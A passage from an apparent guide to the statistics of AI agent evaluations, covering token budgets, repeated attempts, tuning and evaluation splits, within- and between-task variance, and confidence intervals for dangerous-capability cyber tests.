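A small token budget can also hide the difference between two generations of models. AISI measured this with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that tracks progress with a small fixed budget may underestimate both the latest model's capabilities and the rate of progress.

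McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of these gains on six suites. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, and on five they were more consistent at the tasks they could solve. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four, so efficiency contributed to the gains less often.

Evaluators with a fixed budget can make more attempts by shortening each one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. The chance of at least one success rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. For "The Last Ones", splitting 100 million tokens ten ways would leave 10 million per attempt, too few for any model that AISI tested to finish. An evaluator should therefore set the budget per attempt before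 choosing the number of attempts.

### Reworded instructions and deliberate faults

Repeated runs also keep the exact wording of the prompt fixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with tool and login faults that occurred with 20% probability, and with changes to the format of data and tool interfaces.

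They define *outcome consistency* on a task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the task, and average it over the tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure depends on whether the attempts agree, not on whether they succeed. With only five attempts, the measure overstates agents' consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2.

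Other measures compare how the agent worked across attempts. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but perform them in a different order. Their token and compute use also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

*Robustness* is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent normally solves 60% of the tasks, but 57% with faults and 45% with reworded instructions, its robustness is 0.95 to faults and 0.75 to rewording. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format changes but varied widely in their robustness to rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas an agent that misreads its instructions gets no such warning.

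GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and any that lost a detail would have changed the task, so some of the failures may be due to faulty rewordings rather than the agents. The study also used only one scaffold per suite and set the temperature to 0 where possible, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest scores.

The cap at 1 is a problem for danger assessments because it hides better wordings, which an attacker would use. If another wording raises the success rate from 30% to 45%, robustness is 1, the same as if the rate had stayed at 30%. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each wording, or at least the uncapped ratio.

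Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, whereas McFadyen and colleagues find that newer models are more reliable. These findings seem to conflict because the two groups measure different things. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and a new one solves it in three of five, McFadyen and colleagues would count the task as newly solvable, while outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues measure, would fall from 1 to 0.04. The new model is still too unreliable at this task for a company that wants dependable software, but for someone assessing danger, the important result is that it sometimes succeeds where the old model never did.

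### Tune, freeze and repeat

An evaluator has to try several set-ups to elicit a model well, and should do so on tasks that will not count towards the reported score. AISI's protocol asks researchers to set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a pilot study and report changes that didn't help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) credits AISI with a split of the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

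| Set | Usual size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Try things by hand and read the transcripts |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the tasks | Compare prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the tasks | Produce the reported score |

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the guidance notes that the number of tasks in a set matters more than its share. A suite of 40 tasks might be split into 3, 28 and 9. Nine tasks are few for a reported score, so an evaluator with a small suite may prefer to tune on public tasks and keep most of the private ones for the evaluation. Tasks that share a vulnerability belong in the same set, since a prompt tuned on one would reveal how to solve the other. A single large task such as "The Last Ones" can't be split, so the evaluator has to tune on other ranges.

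The procedure then has four steps.

1. Fix the tasks in each set and the rule for choosing a set-up, such as the highest pass@1 on the tuning set.
2. Tune, and log every setting tried, what changed, why, and what happened to the score.
3. Freeze the model version, scaffold code, prompt, tools, compaction rule, feedback, stopping rule, temperature, reasoning effort and token budget.
4. Run all the planned attempts on the evaluation set, with a fresh environment for each.

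After the freeze, the evaluator can still repair a crashed tool under the rules for faulty attempts, but cannot add a hint that would have helped the agent solve an evaluation task until the next evaluation. If the evaluator adds the hint now and repeats the attempts, those tasks become tuning tasks, and the score no longer measures how the set-up performs on tasks it wasn't adjusted for.

### How choosing the best set-up inflates the score

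Suppose an evaluator skips the split, tries several set-ups on the reporting tasks and publishes the highest score. The table shows the expected highest score if every attempt has a 30% chance of success, regardless of the set-up.

| Set-ups tried | 20 attempts with each | 100 attempts with each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 42% | 35% |
| 10 | 46% | 37% |

If an evaluator makes 20 attempts with each of five set-ups, all with a true success rate of 30%, the best score will be at least 40% nearly three times out of four. That score is due to luck, and new attempts with the same set-up would average 30%. Running the best-scoring set-up again on the same tasks is enough to remove this luck. Running it on new tasks does too, and also shows whether the evaluator has fitted the prompt to the original tasks.

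An attacker benefits from a set-up that is really better, but not from the evaluator's luck, so the fact that attackers would pick the best set-up doesn't fully justify using the highest score in a danger assessment. Nor is an overestimate always the safer mistake, because inflated scores can make another model look safer by comparison. If a developer tried ten set-ups with last year's model and only one with an equally capable new model, the old model would score 46% on average and the new one 30% in the example with 20 attempts.

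Tuning on too few attempts has the opposite risk, because the evaluator may freeze the worse set-up and get a final score that is too low. With 20 attempts each, a set-up with a true success rate of 30% will outscore one with a true rate of 40% in about one comparison out of five. Repeating the evaluation after the freeze will not correct this error.

### Changing one choice at a time

After the main attempts, a sensitivity check shows how much the score depends on the frozen choices. The evaluator changes one of them, keeps the rest and runs the same tasks again. The following changes cover the main choices:

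- double the token budget, if the curve has not flattened;
- replace the prompt with several rewordings that a person has checked for lost details;
- use a different scaffold with the same tools;
- change the point at which the scaffold summarises the conversation, or what it keeps;
- add or remove feedback on submitted answers.

Each variant needs enough attempts to separate its effect from chance. If two identical set-ups each have a true success rate of 30% and are run 100 times, their measured success rates will differ by seven percentage points or more about 30% of the time. The evaluator should alternate attempts between the variants, as in a comparison of two models.

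Automation makes it easy to test many variants. *prism automating science of evals research* describes a tool that uses language-model agents to propose changes to an evaluation, run them and compare the model's behaviour. But the more variants evaluators try, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance, so they need to check any surprising result with fresh attempts.

If a variant scores much higher than the frozen set-up, the evaluator should report both scores as evidence that the frozen set-up missed some of the model's ability. The variant's score can replace the original only after a new evaluation on unused tasks, unless a standard prescribes the set-up.

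Changing the scaffold, prompt or token budget one at a time can miss effects that appear only when they change together. For example, if an agent's scaffold stops when the context window is full, doubling the budget may not help, and adding compaction may not help while the budget is small. Making both changes could let the agent finish a task it had always failed. An evaluator who can run only one combined variant should therefore pair the larger budget with the scaffold best able to use it.

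## How many attempts to run

Once the set-up is frozen, the number of attempts needed depends on the question. Five runs of each agent on a 40-task suite can be enough to show that one beats the other by ten percentage points. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 1% on a single task, the evaluator needs 299 attempts, all of them failures.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents each make *n* runs of the same suite, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs then has a variance of σ²/*n*, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/*n*. The evaluator chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and two error rates. α is the chance of announcing a difference when the agents are equally good, and β is the chance of missing a true difference of size δ. Each agent then needs

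*n* = 2 (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² σ² / δ²

runs, where *z*(*x*) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *x*. For the common choices of α = 5% and β = 20%, the two values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes *n* ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments, the standard deviation between runs (σ) was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points on 500 tasks. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent. Scores on a small suite vary more between runs because luck on individual tasks averages out less. If each task is as noisy as in the large suite, σ on 40 tasks is 1.5 × √(500/40), or about 5.3 points.

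| Tasks | σ (points) | Difference to detect | Runs per agent | Attempts by both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 10 points | 5 | 400 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 5 points | 18 | 1,440 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 2 points | 111 | 8,880 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,000 attempts on either suite, because the precision of a score on a fixed suite depends on the total number of attempts.

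These numbers are minimums. They assume that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs needs about one more run per agent. After a pilot of five runs, the true σ could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A β of 20% also means missing one real improvement in five. If missing an increase in dangerous capability would have serious consequences, the evaluator can set β to 5%, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point difference from five to eight.

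### Variation within and between tasks

The evaluator can estimate σ more precisely from the results on individual tasks. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the outcome of one attempt has variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. The average of these variances over the tasks is the *within-task variance*, *w*. The *between-task variance*, *b*, is the variance of the probabilities *pᵢ* across tasks, and it is large when some tasks are much harder for the agent than others.

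A suite of 40 tasks might have an average success rate of 30%, with within-task variance *w* = 0.1125 and between-task variance *b* = 0.0975. These add up to 0.21, the variance of a single attempt at a randomly chosen task (0.3 × 0.7). The value of *w* is the same as in the 500-task example, since √(0.1125/500) is 1.5%.

The *standard error* is the standard deviation that an average would have if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment. For *N* tasks with *K* attempts at each, it depends on whether the score describes this fixed suite or all similar tasks:

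- for the fixed suite, √(*w* / (*N K*));
- for the wider population, √(*b* / *N* + *w* / (*N K*)).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the version for the wider population by treating the tasks as random draws from it. For the 40-task suite, the two formulas give:

| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error, fixed suite | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
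| 1 | 40 | 5.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 80 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 4.9 |

Five attempts per task cut the error for the fixed suite by more than half, but cut the error for the wider population of tasks by only a quarter. No number of attempts can bring the error for the wider population below 4.9 points, because another set of 40 tasks might have been easier or harder.

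Treating the 200 attempts as independent draws would give a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points, which is too large for the fixed suite and too small for the wider population of tasks. Miller warns against this calculation because attempts at the same task are related. AISI notes that repetitions are nested within tasks and tasks within domains, and warns that conventional analysis can under- or overestimate a model's capabilities.

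The evaluator needs at least two attempts per task to estimate the two parts. If the agent solves a task in a share *p̂* of its *K* attempts, the estimate of that task's variance is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). Averaging these estimates over the tasks gives an estimate of *w*. To estimate *b*, the evaluator subtracts *w*/*K*, the part due to luck, from the variance of *p̂* across tasks.

### When more tasks beat more attempts

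For estimates about the wider population of tasks, more tasks are always better than more attempts per task if every attempt costs the same and the tasks already exist. With 200 attempts and the variances above, trying 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error rises to 3.9 points for 100 tasks tried twice each, 5.5 for 40 tasks tried five times each, and 7.4 for 20 tasks tried ten times each.

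Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* why a fixed total number of attempts gives a more precise estimate when spread over more tasks. The within-task part of the error stays constant, and only adding tasks reduces the rest. They calculate that four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a 68% lower standard error than 40 attempts at each of 10. Their example assumes that between-task variance is five times within-task variance, a higher ratio than in any of their own experiments, but the reduction would still be 65% if the two were equal.

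New tasks are expensive to build, however, especially realistic networks. If adding a task costs *c*ₜ and one attempt costs *c*ₐ, the best number of attempts per task for a given total budget is

*K* = √((*w*/*b*) × (*c*ₜ/*c*ₐ)).

If a task costs $5,000 to build and an attempt costs $85, the best plan with the variances above is about eight attempts per task. If the evaluator expects to reuse each task in ten evaluations, the cost of building it is $500 per evaluation, and two or three attempts are enough.

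Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to compare two agents, A and B, across the wider population:

*N* = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² (ω² + *w*_A/*K*_A + *w*_B/*K*_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true success rates. If the suite is fixed, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so ω² drops out and the formula reduces to the one for runs. In the 40-task example, ω² is 0.0975 if both agents have the same between-task variance and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take 112 tasks with five attempts per agent at each task, or 77 tasks with unlimited attempts. Five runs of the 40 tasks are therefore enough to reliably detect a 10-point difference on this suite, but not across tasks of this kind in general.

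More attempts still help when within-task variance is large. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) alongside accuracy. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

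ICC = *b* / (*b* + *w*).

An ICC of 1 means the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. An ICC of 0 means its chance of success is the same on every task, so the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the outcome of the next attempt at the same task. The ICC of the 40-task suite above is 0.46.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. They also tested eight configurations on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, again with 64 attempts per question. Another language model, o4-mini, graded the answers.

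| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3, the hardest (26) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The other six configurations on FRAMES had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the eight and had the lowest ICC.

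Scores can vary more from run to run even when the ICC is higher. On GAIA Level 3, the figures from Mustahsan and colleagues imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so the score from a single run over the 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. The ICC still rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they interpret as a gain in consistency. GPT-4o failed nearly every time, so its attempts had little room to differ. A suite of very hard tasks can therefore produce both a low ICC and a stable score. To choose the number of attempts, the evaluator needs *w* and *b* themselves, since two suites with the same ICC can need very different numbers of attempts.

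The ICC estimates stabilised after about 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA Levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on Level 3. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64. Most of this drop occurs because Mustahsan and colleagues estimate *b* from the variance of the question averages without subtracting *w*/*K*, so chance variation inflates the estimate when *K* is small. Given the variances measured with 64 attempts, this error alone should produce an ICC of about 0.35 with 8 attempts and 0.33 with 16, close to the 0.34 and 0.32 they report. An evaluator who subtracts *w*/*K* should need fewer attempts than they recommend.

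### How unstable individual tasks can be

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran a test of coding agents five times with the same model, GLM-5.1. The test pairs each of 16 scenarios with a neutral and an impolite simulated user, for 32 combinations. The agent passed the automated checks in all five runs on 15 combinations, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

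| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

These counts imply a within-task variance of 0.13, slightly more than in the 40-task example, and a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate of a single run. Podivilov and colleagues call their benchmark stable because its overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The index averages the pass rate with five sets of grades from a language model, and those grades changed less between runs. An evaluator who needs to know whether the agent completes the tasks should base the number of attempts on the variation in the pass rate, since little of it shows up in the index.

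Some of the 15 combinations that the agent always passed may be unstable too. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt passes five times in a row 59% of the time.

Partial scores can also vary widely between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks across 23 business applications and gave credit for each checkpoint reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 in three attempts at one personnel task. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. For four models, the best score in three attempts averaged about 8 points higher than the score from a single attempt.

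Shi and colleagues chose the two tasks to illustrate the problem, so the size of these swings may not be typical. They restored the applications to the same state before every attempt and attribute the swings to early choices by the agent, such as which application to open first. But a reset does not control the speed of the applications or the model's server, so these may also have contributed.

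### When every attempt fails

An evaluator who sees no success in *m* attempts can still calculate how high the success rate might be. If the true rate is *p*, all *m* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

If an agent fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%, because an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. For a larger number of attempts *m*, the bound is about 3/*m*.

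| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | Less than 0.0001% |

An agent that succeeds on average once in every four or five attempts could therefore still fail ten times in a row. These bounds assume that the task works and that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

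Running this many attempts is affordable on short tasks but can be expensive or slow on long ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on long command-line tasks. The average attempt used 9.8 million tokens, cost $10.80 and lasted 89 minutes, so 59 attempts would cost about $640 and 299 about $3,200. At AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt on "The Last Ones", they would cost about $5,000 and $25,000. On Zero Energy, 299 attempts of 15.4 hours each would take 192 days if run one after another.

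A 1% bound may still be too weak for the threat model. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can afford 117 attempts has a 69% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 6,800 attempts, all of them failures, which would cost roughly $580,000. In general, this standard requires about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker can make. Evaluators therefore cannot rule out success by a persistent attacker at a reasonable cost using complete attempts alone. A safety claim of this kind needs other evidence, such as a step that the agent consistently cannot perform.

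Spreading the attempts over a suite leaves the success rate on each task uncertain. If an agent tries 40 tasks once each and fails them all, the upper bound on its average success rate is 7%. But it could still have an even chance of solving one particular task, since it would then fail a single attempt half the time. If one task matters most for the capability threshold, the evaluator should give it most of the attempts.

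### Stopping early

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can succeed at all may stop at the first confirmed success. If the plan allows up to 59 attempts, an agent with a 30% success rate will need about three on average, one with a 5% rate will need about 19, and one that never succeeds will use all 59.

But stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate. If the evaluator reports one success divided by the number of attempts, an agent with a true rate of 30% will score about 52% on average, because early successes count heavily. To get an unbiased estimate, the evaluator can continue until a preset number of successes, *r*, where *r* is at least two, and report (*r* − 1)/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the total number of attempts.

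A *sequential probability ratio test* can help decide between two success rates. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a rate of 5% from 30%, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. After each attempt, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far are at 30% than at 5%. A success multiplies this ratio by 6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.74. The test ends in favour of 30% when the ratio reaches 19 and in favour of 5% when it falls to 1/19, so it ends early if the first two attempts succeed or the first ten fail. On average it takes about 10 attempts if the true rate is 30% and 14 if it is 5%, compared with 24 for a fixed-length test with the same error limits.

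The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule before starting. Someone who compares two equally good agents at five evenly spaced points during the runs, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the usual 5% level, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Requiring significance at about 1.6% at each of the five points brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%.

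### Extra attempts on borderline tasks

Repeated attempts at a task that the agent always solves do not make the average score more precise, so an evaluator can move them to tasks with mixed results. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks in a set of 40, and always or never solves the rest. Five attempts at every task give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the same 200 attempts into eight at each borderline task and two at each of the others reduces it to 2.0 points. The evaluator must average the tasks' success rates, since pooling the attempts would give the borderline tasks too much weight.

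Evaluators can seriously bias a score if they use results that count towards it to decide which tasks get more attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task and adds six more only if one succeeded and the other failed. If the true success rate on a task is 10%, both attempts will fail 81% of the time, leaving its score at zero. The task's average score will be 4.6%, less than half the true rate. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using an earlier pilot to set the number of attempts and then scoring only the new ones.

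In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator may need to run more attempts at tasks the agent has always failed. These attempts barely improve the precision of the average, but they can reveal a rare success on a task where it would matter most.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Rare successes are easier to study if the evaluator can measure the stages of a task separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this *milestone method* in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided a task into steps, started the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates:

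*P*(task) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2 after step 1) × … × *P*(last step after the one before).

Suppose a task has three steps and the agent completes each one 20% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.8%. A hundred full attempts would all fail 45% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated success rate would be 0.89 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. Attempting each step a hundred times and multiplying the three success rates would reduce the standard error to 0.28 points. If the steps are about equally long, this takes about the same total compute, since each attempt covers only a third of the task.

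Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA. They compared 100 complete attempts at each task with 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a complete attempt as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the method gave good estimates, and the measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on one task. When they graded only the final answer, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks.

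The underestimate arises because the agent can often reach the goal by another route or complete the steps in another order, which multiplying the milestone success rates doesn't account for. The product therefore cannot serve as an upper bound on danger. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the problem to be worse on complex ones. A network attack usually offers several routes, and AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so its designers had no sequence to divide into milestones.

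Milestones are still useful for finding what stopped an agent. The early Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, and starting it next to the industrial equipment would have tested the later stage directly. But a person who sets up the later starting point may leave a tidier network and better notes than the agent would have, which can make the next step easier, or may use tools that the agent handles badly.

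Partial credit for checkpoints also gives evaluators more information about each complete attempt, but it measures progress rather than success. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the checkpoint credit but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. They point out that an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints would pass all of them 54% of the time. A rise in partial credit can give early warning that a model is approaching success, but evaluators cannot convert partial credit into a success rate without knowing how failures at different checkpoints are related.

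### Expert help and rare-event sampling

When an agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a second method, *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model proposes *N* actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action likely to make progress. If that action is number *i* on the list, the method treats the agent's chance of getting through the step without help as 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). It then multiplies these values over all the steps.

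Even when the expert picks the top action, this value is only 1/2. An agent that needed no help in ten steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, even if it would succeed every time. In their experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates correlated little with the measured success rates and were always too low, and they call the method unreliable for safety decisions. The method can still uncover rare behaviour, because a run that succeeds with a few small hints shows that the model can do most of the work. The evaluator should report such a run as an assisted success and not convert it into a probability.

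Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from fields that study rare events, such as *weighted ensemble sampling*. An evaluator would start many attempts with equal weights and save the environment and conversation at intervals. At each interval, the evaluator would copy the attempts that are furthest ahead and divide each one's weight among its copies. The evaluator would also randomly drop some of the attempts that lag behind and transfer their weight to similar ones that continue. The total weight of the attempts that succeed estimates the success rate. The measure of progress only affects which attempts are copied or dropped, so a success by an unexpected route still counts, and a poor measure makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Højmark and colleagues did not test the method on agents. The method would also require exact copies of a running network, which are much harder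 to make than copies of a single container.

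## Calculating and reporting the uncertainty

In AISI's April result, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. That range covers only chance variation between attempts at one task with one set-up. For a suite of tasks, the evaluator also has to decide how to treat repeated attempts at the same task. Statistical intervals don't include some of the largest uncertainties, such as how to score cheating.

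### One task and a few attempts

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of *m* attempts, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *m*).

For three successes in ten runs, the formula gives an interval of 2% to 58%, which looks plausible, but for ten failures it gives 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that the agent can never succeed. With one or two successes, the lower limit is negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes both faults and shows with simulated data that the interval is usually too narrow even when it looks sensible. With 100 questions, the paper's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

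With ten attempts and rare successes, the shortfall is much larger. An agent with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the normal interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Over all possible results, the normal interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time.

The *Wilson interval*, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, consists of every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error comes from *p* itself instead of *p̂*, so it does not vanish after ten failures. Solving for *p* gives the limits

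(*p̂* + *z*²/(2*m*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*m* + *z*²/(4*m*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*m*),

with *z* = 1.96. The table also shows the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is.

| Successes in ten | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
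| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because the exact interval is wider than necessary. With ten attempts and a true rate of 10%, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time, slightly less than its nominal level. If a safety decision depends on one of the limits, the exact interval is the safer choice.

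They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which requires a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, *c* successes in *m* attempts give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *c* and 1 + *m* − *c*. For three successes in ten attempts, the interval is 11% to 61%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. An evaluator who had expected a rate of about 10%, and weighted that expectation as heavily as ten attempts, would get 6% to 40% from the same data. Because the prior can change the interval this much when there are few attempts, the evaluator has to publish the prior too.

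*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test items, to protect users from tests that are inaccurate in very small samples. For ten independent attempts at a single task, however, the Wilson interval is still worth reporting, because it is wide enough to discourage overconfidence and without it readers would see only the 30% figure.

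### Comparing two checkpoints

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test assumes that the checkpoints are equally good, so the nine successes are equally likely to fall on any nine of the twenty attempts. About 37% of the possible arrangements are at least as uneven as three and six, so the two-sided *p*-value is 0.37. The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten to bring the *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

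Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the difference that runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better. The data are consistent with a slight decline, no change or a very large improvement, so the *p*-value of 0.37 does not show that the checkpoints are equally good. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60% would take 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

Readers often compare two error bars by eye. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian alternative to pass@k, recommends declaring a difference only when the two intervals do not overlap. That rule is too strict, and in a danger assessment it would miss some real increases in capability. For example, if one agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 45 of 100, their Wilson intervals overlap (22% to 40% and 36% to 55%), yet Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.04.

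The opposite mistake is to take overlapping intervals as proof that two models are equal. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, treats two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. Suppose one agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 450 of 1,000. The second interval, 42% to 48%, lies inside the first, but only because ten attempts produce such a wide interval. The first agent's true rate could still be 15%. To show that two agents are equivalent, the evaluator should choose the largest difference that would not matter and check that the whole interval for the difference between their success rates lies within that margin in either direction.

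### From one attempt to five

The interval for one attempt also gives an interval for several independent attempts, because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* always rises with *p*. For *k* = 5, the limits of 11% and 60% give a pass@5 between about 43% and 99%. Cubing the same limits gives a pass^3 between 0.1% and 22%. These ranges assume that attempts do not affect each other and that the attacker can recognise a success.

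Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact variance for the group-counting estimates of pass@k and pass^k. For pass^k with *m* attempts, it is

Σᵣ [C(*k*, *r*) × C(*m* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*m*, *k*)] × (*p*^(2*k* − *r*) − *p*^(2*k*)),

where *r* runs from 1 to *k*. The bracket is the chance that two groups of *k* attempts, each drawn at random from the same *m*, have exactly *r* attempts in common. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* gives the variance for pass@k. The evaluator does not know *p* and has to substitute the observed rate.

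For a single task with few attempts, this method has the same faults as the normal interval. After three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 92% with a standard error of 21 points, so the normal interval would run from 51% to 133%. After ten failures in ten attempts, the standard error is zero, so the interval would have no width. The exact variance is more useful for a suite, where the evaluator adds up the variances of many tasks.

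### Repeated attempts are not extra tasks

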